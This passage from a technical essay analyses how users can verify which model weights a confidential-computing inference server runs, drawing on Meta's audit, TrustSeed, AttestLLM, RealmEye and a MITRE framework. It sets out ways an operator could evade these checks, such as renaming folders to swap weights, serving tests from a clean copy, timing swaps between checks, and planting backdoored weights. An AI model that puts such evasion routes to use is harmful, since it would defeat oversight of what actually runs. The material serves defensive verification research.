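| Clients and VMs did not check the namespace of a proof | They could accept an entry from an unmonitored test log | Resolved |
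| Proofs did not expire | An operator could return to an old version with known flaws | Resolved |
| Model files used a format that can contain code | A model could take control of the VM | Resolved |
| The hash of a folder did not cover its file names | The server could load the wrong file from a logged folder | Unresolved |
| Log entries were not linked to each other | Cloudflare could show different histories to different people | Unresolved |

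Hess and colleagues found the first problem by altering a file and starting the VM. The program that checks the files reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway because its settings only made it wait for the check to finish and did not require the check to succeed. Testing only with correct files would never have revealed this. After Meta corrected the settings, the main service did not start if the check failed.

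The fifth problem affects which model the server runs. Meta calculated the hash of a folder as

D = H(H(f_1) || H(f_2) || …)

where f_1, f_2 and so on are the contents of the files, in alphabetical order of their names. The names themselves were not included.

Suppose Meta logs a folder with the approved weights in "model" and some other weights in "spare". The server loads "model" and ignores "spare". The host could rename "model" to "backup" and then "spare" to "model". The contents are still in the same order, so D doesn't change, but the server now loads the other weights.

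Meta replied that private files can't contain code that runs in the VM, and that code reviews and access controls make the attack less feasible. The first point matters for the privacy of users' messages, but replacing one set of weights with another doesn't require code. An attacker would still have to get the second set into the logged folder, where a reviewer might notice it. Meta could prevent the substitution by hashing the folder as a single archive with its file names, as Hess and colleagues recommend.

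For the last problem, they suggest that each entry in the log should depend on the previous one:

D_(n+1) = H(D_n, T_(n+1))

Here D_n is the hash of the log up to entry n, and T_(n+1) is the next entry. As with a runtime measurement register, two people who have the same latest value then know they have seen the same history. At present they would have to compare every entry. Meta replied that Cloudflare and Meta would have to work together to exploit the weakness, and that it plans to let people verify the log cryptographically. The October 2026 white paper still describes the log as a simple one maintained by a third party, without a hash tree.

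### Rules for containers at Microsoft and Apple

Other systems limit what a VM will do after boot. Parma, which Microsoft researchers described in 2023, does this for confidential containers. The host sends requests to mount a disk or start a container to an agent inside the VM, which checks them against a policy. The policy lists the dm-verity root hashes of each container's files, the commands it can run and its environment variables. The attestation report includes a hash of the policy, so the verifier can work out in advance everything the agent will allow.

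Such a policy would block an unexpected environment variable like the one in the Trail of Bits audit, provided the host can set one only through the agent. It would also identify the model if the weights were among the containers' files. But if the policy allowed a container to download weights, the container would have to check them itself.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for users' own devices. Its servers run only code that Apple has signed, and they have no remote login that an administrator could use to add more. Apple publishes the measurements of its production software in a transparency log, and users' devices send requests only to servers whose measurements appear there. This design allows fewer changes to a running server than a policy that each customer writes, but Apple has to publish a new release whenever it changes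 the software.

### Releasing the key to a private model

A model's owner can also control which VMs are able to load it. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the key only to VMs that pass attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the procedure as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the finished model and puts it in ordinary storage. The key stays with a key management service.
2. The VM starts, copies the encrypted weights and creates a temporary key pair.
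3. It sends the service an attestation report that contains the temporary public key.
4. The service checks the report, encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The VM decrypts the key and then the weights.

Only the VM that created the temporary key pair can use the reply. The host carries the messages between the VM and the service but can't read the model's key.

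Where the key service runs determines who else could get the weights. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the owner's cloud account could edit the service's rules and decrypt the model. The owner can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but must then secure the network connection and write code that checks attestation reports correctly. The owner can also run the service inside the trusted execution environment so that the key never leaves it, though this is difficult on platforms that offer no permanent storage there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that this third option is effectively required for the two highest security levels in a framework by the research organisation RAND.

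Key release protects the owner against theft but gives a user little assurance about which model is running. The service checks the VM's software before sending the key, and an approved VM could receive keys to several models. As with an encrypted disk, successful decryption doesn't help a user who distrusts the operator, because the operator may hold the key.

#### A key that the owner cannot take back

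The key release service also checks a VM only once, before sending it the key. Suppose the service sends a key to a VM on 1 September. On 10 September, researchers find a serious flaw in the VM's software, and the owner removes that version from the approved list. The service will refuse the next VM that runs that version, but the first VM still has the key and the decrypted weights in memory, and the service cannot make it delete them.

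Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key service and keeping the service offline except when a VM needs to decrypt a high-risk model. These measures help the owner detect misuse and prevent further key releases, but they don't affect keys that VMs already have.

Restarting the VM clears the key from its memory, and the VM has to pass attestation again to get it back. The owner can require regular restarts, but relies on the measured software to carry them out, because a malicious host might keep the VM running. If an attacker has already copied the key out of the VM, restarting doesn't help. The owner can encrypt future versions of the model with a new key, but the attacker can still decrypt any stored copy of the old version.

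The owner can at least delay releasing the key until the VM has completed its other checks. In Li and colleagues' experiment, this would have kept the adapter's key from the VMs that rejected their base weights.

### Flexible updates and the code behind them

With a verified disk, the verifier has to trust the boot software, the kernel's disk checks and the inference server. With a measured loader, it also has to trust the package loader, the attestation agent, the code that reads manifests and proofs, the software that keeps the clock and revocation list up to date, and the company that signs the log. An error in any of these could admit the wrong model, as the audit's findings on namespaces and failed checks show.

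Programs the loader admits can also threaten it. At Meta's request, Hess and colleagues reviewed a plan to load applications separately from the base VM image. They warned that an application that broke out of its container could produce attestation reports with false measurements of itself. They considered this a significant change from the existing system, in which the launch measurement covered the application. They recommended that the VM refuse any package without a valid proof, so that an attacker would at least have to publish a malicious package before using it. Publication leaves evidence for investigators but doesn't protect the first users affected.

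The amount of work needed to review all this code depends on how often it changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loader could serve many models without frequent updates, so one careful review might stay valid for a long time. But Meta releases a new base image every week to include the latest kernel fixes. The package loader may be identical in most of these images, but a reviewer has to confirm that each time.

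The best way to confirm that an image matches its published source code is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same program. At the time of the audit, Meta's images were not fully reproducible. Hess and colleagues pointed out that changing a single instruction in one program could add a backdoor. Meta has since introduced automated builds that record where each component came from. This makes it harder for a single employee to tamper with an image, but outsiders still can't verify one from its source code alone.

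For a service with one model that rarely changes, I would use a verified disk, because the measured loader's extra code brings little benefit. A service with many models can combine the two methods. The loader could accept only a root hash with a valid proof from the log, and leave dm-verity to check the weights as the server reads them. The loader would then handle 32 bytes instead of 140 GB, and its code could be much simpler. The root hash would also cover the file names that Meta's folder hash left out.

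## Detecting changes to weights already in memory

A verified disk and a measured loader both check the weights as the server loads them. Afterwards, an operator with access to an update call, or an attacker who has taken over the server, can still change the copy in GPU memory. A new attestation report doesn't reveal the change if it contains only launch measurements, because those stay the same after launch.

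Repeated evidence has to contain a value that would change if the weights changed. The most direct one is a new hash of the weights in memory, but hashing the 140 GB example at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. Researchers have therefore looked for faster ways to detect a change, such as recording when the memory was last written, recording everything that has entered the program, or testing how the model behaves.

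### Recording the last change

In *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2021), De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues studied this problem on simple devices such as sensors. Malware can infect such a device after one check and erase itself before the next, so both checks return the correct hash. They solve this with a small circuit that detects writes to the program's memory.

One version uses a trusted clock to record the time of the latest write. Suppose a verifier checks the device at 10:00 and again at 11:00. If the second report gives 9:30 as the time of the last write, nothing changed between the two checks. If malware had arrived at 10:20 and restored the original program at 10:40, the report would give 10:40 instead. The other version works without a clock. After a write, the device stores the next challenge the verifier sends and keeps it until the memory changes again, so the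 verifier can tell which check was the first after the change.

A circuit that records changes to memory suits a microcontroller, which has one small processor and runs its program from a fixed place in memory. A GPU server is harder to monitor this way because its weights are spread over several GPUs, and the same memory holds the KV cache, which changes with every token. The circuit would need to know which addresses contain weights, and software decides where to put them. The server could also leave the approved weights untouched and answer from a different model loaded elsewhere in memory, in which case the record for the approved weights would still show no change.

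The measurements that NVIDIA lists for its GPUs do not include a last-write record, so adding one would probably require new hardware or firmware.

### Measuring everything that enters the program

Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, which they presented in February 2026, record what enters a protected program instead of what changes inside it. They start from the observation that attacks on a program's memory begin with a write that the user did not expect. A more privileged component therefore hashes every input before the program receives it:

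E_i = H(E_(i−1), x_i)

Here x_i is the i-th input and E_i is the value after that input. This has the same form as extending a runtime measurement register, but the program does not control what goes into the chain, so a compromised inference server could not leave an input out. If an attacker takes over the server with a malicious input, that input is in the chain before it can do any harm.

The prototype for AMD SEV-SNP uses the processor's privilege levels. The measuring component runs at VMPL 0, the protected program at VMPL 2, and the VM's ordinary kernel, which the design does not trust, at VMPL 3. An input takes the following route:

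1. A program outside the protected area passes the input to the component at VMPL 0.
2. The component copies it into a buffer that the kernel cannot access, hashes that copy and extends the chain.
3. It sets a flag to mark the input as new.
4. The protected program checks the flag, reads the input from the buffer and clears the flag. If the flag isn't set, the program stops, which prevents an attacker from making it process an old input again.
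5. The user receives the answer and the chain's value, recalculates the value from the inputs they sent, and compares the two.

Since the program reads the same copy that the component hashed, nobody can change the input between the two steps.

Huang and colleagues also built a version for Penglai, a research system for RISC-V processors. This version added about 200 lines of trusted code, compared with 2,000 on AMD. On AMD they tested two small image-recognition networks, LeNet-5 and AlexNet. The measurements made training 0.44% to 5.89% slower and inference 0.53% to 18.30% slower, with the smallest slowdowns for large batches. Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on the Penglai version, which ran in an emulator, took 0.47% longer.

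These overheads are low because the inputs were small compared with the computation. Hashing took 1.51 milliseconds per 4 KB on AMD, or about 2.7 MB per second. At that speed, hashing the example's weights as they load would take more than 14 hours. Hashing in PAL\*M was about 200 times faster, so much of this delay probably comes from the implementation. Huang and colleagues identify hashing as the main bottleneck and suggest running it in parallel or on special hardware.

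#### Only for inputs the verifier knows

The user can recalculate the chain only if they know every input. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the design to programs that process public data, have a single user, or have users willing to share their inputs with one another.

The method would not work on the server that the hospital and the bank share, since neither can calculate the expected value without the other's prompts. It could work if the hospital had its own VM. The hospital would know the approved weights and its own prompts, and an update from the operator would add an input that the hospital did not expect. The operator could also keep a separate chain for weights alone, so that customers would not have to share prompts. But then a malicious prompt that exploited a bug in the server would leave no trace in the chain.

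Neither prototype used a GPU. If another machine writes weights directly into GPU memory, as in the fastest transfers LMSYS tested, the weights would bypass a measuring component on the CPU.

### Memory errors

Weights can also change without any program loading or writing them. An attacker can cause errors in the memory chips, for example with Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Such an attack opens no file and makes no update call, so a runtime register, an IMA list and a chain of inputs all stay the same.

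A few errors can ruin a model. Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *TrustSeed*, looked for the weights that would do the most damage if changed and flipped the most significant bit of each. When the language model RoBERTa was used to classify film reviews as positive or negative, three flips reduced its accuracy from 94% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. In GPT-2 Medium, a single flip raised the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 37.7 to about 7 × 10^44. The experiment measured the damage from chosen flips, and causing those exact flips through faulty hardware would be much harder.

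Users would soon notice if a model produced nonsense, but detecting a less harmful error requires hashing the weights in memory or running a sensitive test of the model's behaviour.

### Testing the model with a random challenge

TrustSeed is such a test. The verifier keeps a reference copy of the model and compares its results with those of the remote device. The protocol was designed for small devices that run a model outside a trusted execution environment but have a small one available for security tasks. One check works as follows:

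1. The verifier sends a random token and a secret random seed to the trusted environment on the device.
2. The trusted environment uses the seed to choose some of the model's weights and temporarily changes them. The verifier makes the same changes to its own copy.
3. Both run the model once on the token.
4. The trusted environment hashes the output of the last hidden layer together with the probabilities of the possible outputs, signs the hash and sends it to the verifier.
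5. The verifier compares it with its own hash, and the device undoes the temporary changes.

Without the temporary changes, an attacker could calculate the approved model's answers in advance and replay them. Alsharkawy and colleagues found that changing about 700 weights was enough to make the results hard to predict. Each output bit then differed from its original value at least 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for unrelated outputs.

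The test detected all the deliberate attacks and missed some of the random errors.

| Change to the weights | Models | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on data with a hidden trigger | RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium | Yes |
| A backdoor that changes 2% of the weights | GPT-2 XL | Yes |
| One or three well-chosen bit flips | GPT-2 Medium, RoBERTa | Yes |
| One random bit flip | RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium | About 70% of the time |
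| Seven random bit flips | RoBERTa, GPT-2 Medium | 100% of the time |

The last two rows come from 1,000 repetitions each and are consistent with each other. If each flip has a 30% chance of going undetected, the chance that seven independent flips all go undetected is 0.3^7, or about 0.02%. The paper's abstract claims that the method reliably detects "even single-bit alterations", which is true of the damaging flips but not of random ones.

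One token doesn't use the whole model, which may partly explain the misses. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for each token, and a test with one token reads only one row. The problem would be worse in mixture-of-experts models, because each token passes through only some of the experts, so a verifier would need many tokens to test them all.

The method's main advantage is speed. On a desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU, a check was 41 times faster than hashing all the weights for RoBERTa and 127 times faster for GPT-2 XL. On two small NVIDIA Jetson computers, it was 7 to 30 times faster.

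Applying it to the 70-billion-parameter server would be harder. The verifier needs the weights and enough hardware to run them, which excludes most users and anyone checking a private model. Both sides must also calculate exactly the same numbers, since the smallest difference changes the hash. Different types of GPU, or different versions of the same software, may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Alsharkawy and colleagues treat a model's calculations as deterministic and do not address this problem. A verifier could compare the numbers themselves and allow small differences, but then small changes to the weights might also pass.

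### Checking randomly chosen layers

*AttestLLM* can check weights without using a reference copy each time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed it for manufacturers that want to stop resellers from replacing the language model on a phone or similar device. Before shipping the device, the manufacturer slightly adjusts the weights so that each layer carries a watermark, a hidden sequence of bits. The trusted environment holds the secret key for reading the watermarks.

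While the model generates text, the trusted environment regularly picks a few layers at random and copies them into its own memory. It runs each layer on stored test inputs and extracts the bits from the output. If any bit is wrong, it stops the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families with 1 to 15 billion parameters. Every layer of the watermarked models passed the check, and no layer of the unmarked ones did. Checking every 100 tokens lengthened text generation by an average of 8.3% for 8-bit models and 9.3% for 4-bit ones. Running the whole model inside the trusted environment took several times as long as running it outside.

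The chance of missing a change depends on how many layers it affects. Suppose a model has M layers, of which someone has altered t, and each check examines k of them. The alteration escapes r checks with probability

P = [C(M − t, k) / C(M, k)]^r

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For Qwen3-8B, with 36 layers, 4 altered layers and 4 layers per check, one check misses the change 61% of the time. Over a conversation of 1,000 tokens, with ten checks, this falls to 0.7%. If only one layer is altered, the change escapes all ten checks 31% of the time, and the verifier needs 40 checks to reduce this below 1%. A complete swap to an unmarked model fails the first check.

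The formula assumes that an altered layer always fails the check. When Zhang and colleagues retrained four of the 32 layers in Llama 3 8B, exactly those four failed. But they designed the watermark to survive compression, so a small enough edit might also leave all the hidden bits readable. The watermark shows that a layer came from the manufacturer, but not that all its weights are unchanged. Adding the watermark also changes the weights, so a watermarked copy of a public model could not match the public model's hash.

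### One model for the test and another for users

An operator could try to pass either test by keeping the approved model ready for checks and answering users with a different one. The 140 GB of weights fill most of two 80 GB GPUs, so a second model of that size would need at least two more, which a large operator could easily afford.

Alsharkawy and colleagues rely on a time limit, arguing that an attacker who intercepted the temporary changes and applied them to a clean copy would take too long to reply. That may be true on a small device, but a server could already have a clean copy in GPU memory, where changing 700 weights and running one token would take very little time. The seed also identifies the request as a test, so the server could use the clean copy to answer it.

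Zhang and colleagues address this attack with an on-device hypervisor that monitors the running model's memory pages and blocks the model if they change. The same mechanism is meant to catch a LoRA adapter, which a check of the base layers would miss. It works only if the operating system correctly reports which pages the model uses. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the operating system, but an operator who administers the server usually does.

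In a confidential VM, the measured code would have to guarantee that tests and users' requests go to the same weights. A verifier who trusts the code to do that could also trust it to hash those weights. The behavioural test would still be faster than a hash and could detect memory errors, but I don't think it can replace measured code as evidence against a dishonest operator.

Verifiers could instead disguise their tests as ordinary prompts and send them through ordinary connections, so that the operator can't identify the tests and treat them differently. But verifiers would see only the model's answers, and a backdoor activated by a secret trigger would leave the answers to other prompts almost unchanged.

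### Inspecting a VM from a protected layer

The code that performs a check also needs protection from an attacker who controls the VM's kernel. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts this code outside the VM, in the Realm Management Monitor of Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture. The monitor is trusted software that manages confidential VMs and, unlike the host's hypervisor, can read their memory.

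The monitor pauses the VM, reads the kernel's data directly from memory, encrypts the result and sends it to the VM's owner. It makes no calls to the VM's kernel, so a compromised kernel can't return false results. In a test with Diamorphine, real malware that hides programs from administrators, Qu and colleagues found the hidden program and the altered entries in the kernel's system call table.

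Such a list of programs would also reveal a second inference server that an operator had started without recording it in a runtime register. Diamorphine hides a program only from ordinary tools and leaves it in the kernel's own list, but more advanced malware could alter that list too, so the method is not perfect.

If the host can detect that an inspection is coming, it can warn malware in the VM to restore everything to normal beforehand. RealmEye therefore has a periodic mode in which the monitor sets the inspection times itself. The calls that start the VM look the same to the host whether or not an inspection follows. In RealmEye's on-demand mode, and in 00SEVen, an earlier system for AMD processors, inspection requests pass through the host, which can see each one.

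RealmEye does not check model weights. Hashing the example's weights this way would interrupt the service for 70 seconds, because the VM stays paused during an inspection. The monitor also reads only the VM's main memory, while a large model's weights are in GPU memory. It can block writes to chosen main-memory pages and detect any attempt to change them, which is close to the last-write record that De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proposed, but it cannot do this for GPU memory.

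The system remains a prototype. No commercial hardware with this architecture was available, so Qu and colleagues tested it in a simulator that does not model the processor's caches. Searching for the system-call table took 192 million processor cycles in the simulator, and nobody yet knows how long it would take on a real machine. The inspection results go to the VM's owner, so if the owner is the operator whom users distrust, the monitor would have to send them to someone else.

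### A framework for continuous attestation

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to organise repeated checks. It is a public review draft from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and two security companies. It divides the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware, the image layer covers the software the VM loads, and the runtime layer covers what happens afterwards.

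The runtime layer produces new evidence at regular intervals, by default every 60 seconds. This evidence includes hashes of important kernel tables, the list of kernel modules, newly started programs and outgoing network connections. A component inside or next to the trusted execution environment compares the evidence with the expected values and publishes a signed result. If no evidence arrives for two intervals, the system reports a failure, so an attacker can't avoid detection by stopping the VM from sending evidence.

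A failed check cancels every earlier approval, and the owner's key service can then refuse further requests. However, the VM keeps any keys and weights it already has.

The draft also contains controls for AI systems, which it assigns to the existing layers.

| What the control covers | How the framework checks it |
| --- | --- |
| Model weights | By authenticated encryption, when the VM decrypts them |
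| Origin of the weights, tokenizer and settings | By a signature on the list of files |
| Data sources for answers | Against a signed list, with connections monitored at run time |
| System prompts and safety filters | By a hash, when the server loads the files |
| Behaviour of the inference process | By monitoring its system calls and connections |
| Gradual changes in the model's answers | By an external tool, with the format still undefined |

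The weights are in the image layer, so the 60-second checks do not cover them. Spina and colleagues explain that hashing very large weight files at boot would take too long, and that authenticated encryption gives equivalent assurance during decryption. But decryption happens only once, and authenticated encryption, like disk encryption, doesn't help a user who distrusts the operator holding the key.

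When the operator uses SGLang's call for updating weights from disk, the server process keeps running, the kernel doesn't change and the update needs no outgoing connection, so all the runtime checks could pass. The system-call monitor might raise an alert if the server suddenly reads 140 GB, but only if someone has defined this as unusual. An update over the network might be easier to detect, since the server may have to connect to a machine that is not on the approved list.

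The framework allows operators to add evidence, and a hash of the weights in memory would fit into the runtime layer. However, hashing the example's weights once takes longer than the default interval. Operators must also disclose the limits of their monitoring, so a verifier should check whether the disclosure covers weights after loading.

### How often to check

LMSYS's swap times are short enough for an operator to evade regular checks at known times. Random times improve the verifier's odds. Suppose a verifier makes one check in every interval of T seconds, and a swap lasts s seconds, with s less than T. The swap escapes the check with probability

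P = 1 − s/T

This formula rests on several assumptions:

- The check is equally likely to happen at any moment in the interval.
- The operator can't predict it, and can't tell when it has happened.
- The swap begins and ends within one interval.
- The check is instantaneous and always detects an unapproved model.

The duration s must include the time to install the other model and to restore the approved one, since the memory contains unapproved weights during both. The following table uses LMSYS's transfer times, which come from servers outside confidential VMs, and assumes that the other model answers users for ten seconds.

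| Model and transfer method | Duration of the swap | Chance of escape, T = 60 s | Chance of escape, T = 600 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.5-Air, direct transfer | 15.2 s | 75% | 97% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, broadcast | 20.0 s | 67% | 97% |
| Kimi K2, direct transfer | 24.4 s | 59% | 96% |
| Kimi K2, broadcast | 116.6 s | Less than 0.1% | 81% |

(In the third column, the last swap is longer than T, so the formula doesn't apply. The figure is the operator's best chance if the swap is timed to fall across two intervals.)

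Even with a check every minute, an operator who swaps GLM-4.5-Air once, perhaps to answer one important request, will probably escape detection. If the operator makes repeated swaps in different intervals, the chance that all of them escape is only 5% for ten swaps and less than 1% for 16. An operator with enough GPU memory for both models could avoid the transfers. Each swap would then last only the ten seconds needed to answer, and a single swap's chance of escaping would rise to 83%.

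The second assumption is easy to violate. If the operator notices a check ten seconds into a minute, the remaining 50 seconds are safe for a swap. A verifier can prevent this by drawing the waiting time before each check from an exponential distribution with an average of T, so that the operator can't use past checks to predict the next one. The chance of escape becomes e^(−s/T), or 78% instead of 75% for the first swap in the table. This small increase seems worth accepting, because a check that pauses the server or uses its GPUs would be hard to hide from the operator.

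Hashing the weights takes time, but this can help the verifier. Measured code inside the VM could read the weights continuously in 4 MiB pieces and compare each piece with its approved hash. At 2 GB per second, it would read about 30 GB during a 15.2-second swap. If the operator had replaced the whole model, the first piece the code read would almost certainly fail to match its approved hash.

An operator could alter part of the model after the code had read it, use the altered weights, and restore the originals before the next pass. Reading the pieces in a new random order on each pass makes this much harder. A change to one piece for 15.2 seconds would still escape a 70-second pass 78% of the time, but a change to 20 pieces would escape less than 1% of the time. The verifier would need reference hashes for the weights in the format and layout that the GPUs use, and the code would have to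 read the copy used to answer users, along with any adapters. These figures are calculations, and the effect of constant reading on a busy server's performance is unknown.

Users may already have acted on an answer by the time a check fails. To prevent this, the server could hold each answer until the code completes a full pass over the weights. That would add at least 70 seconds to every reply, which might be acceptable for reviewing documents overnight but not for a chatbot.
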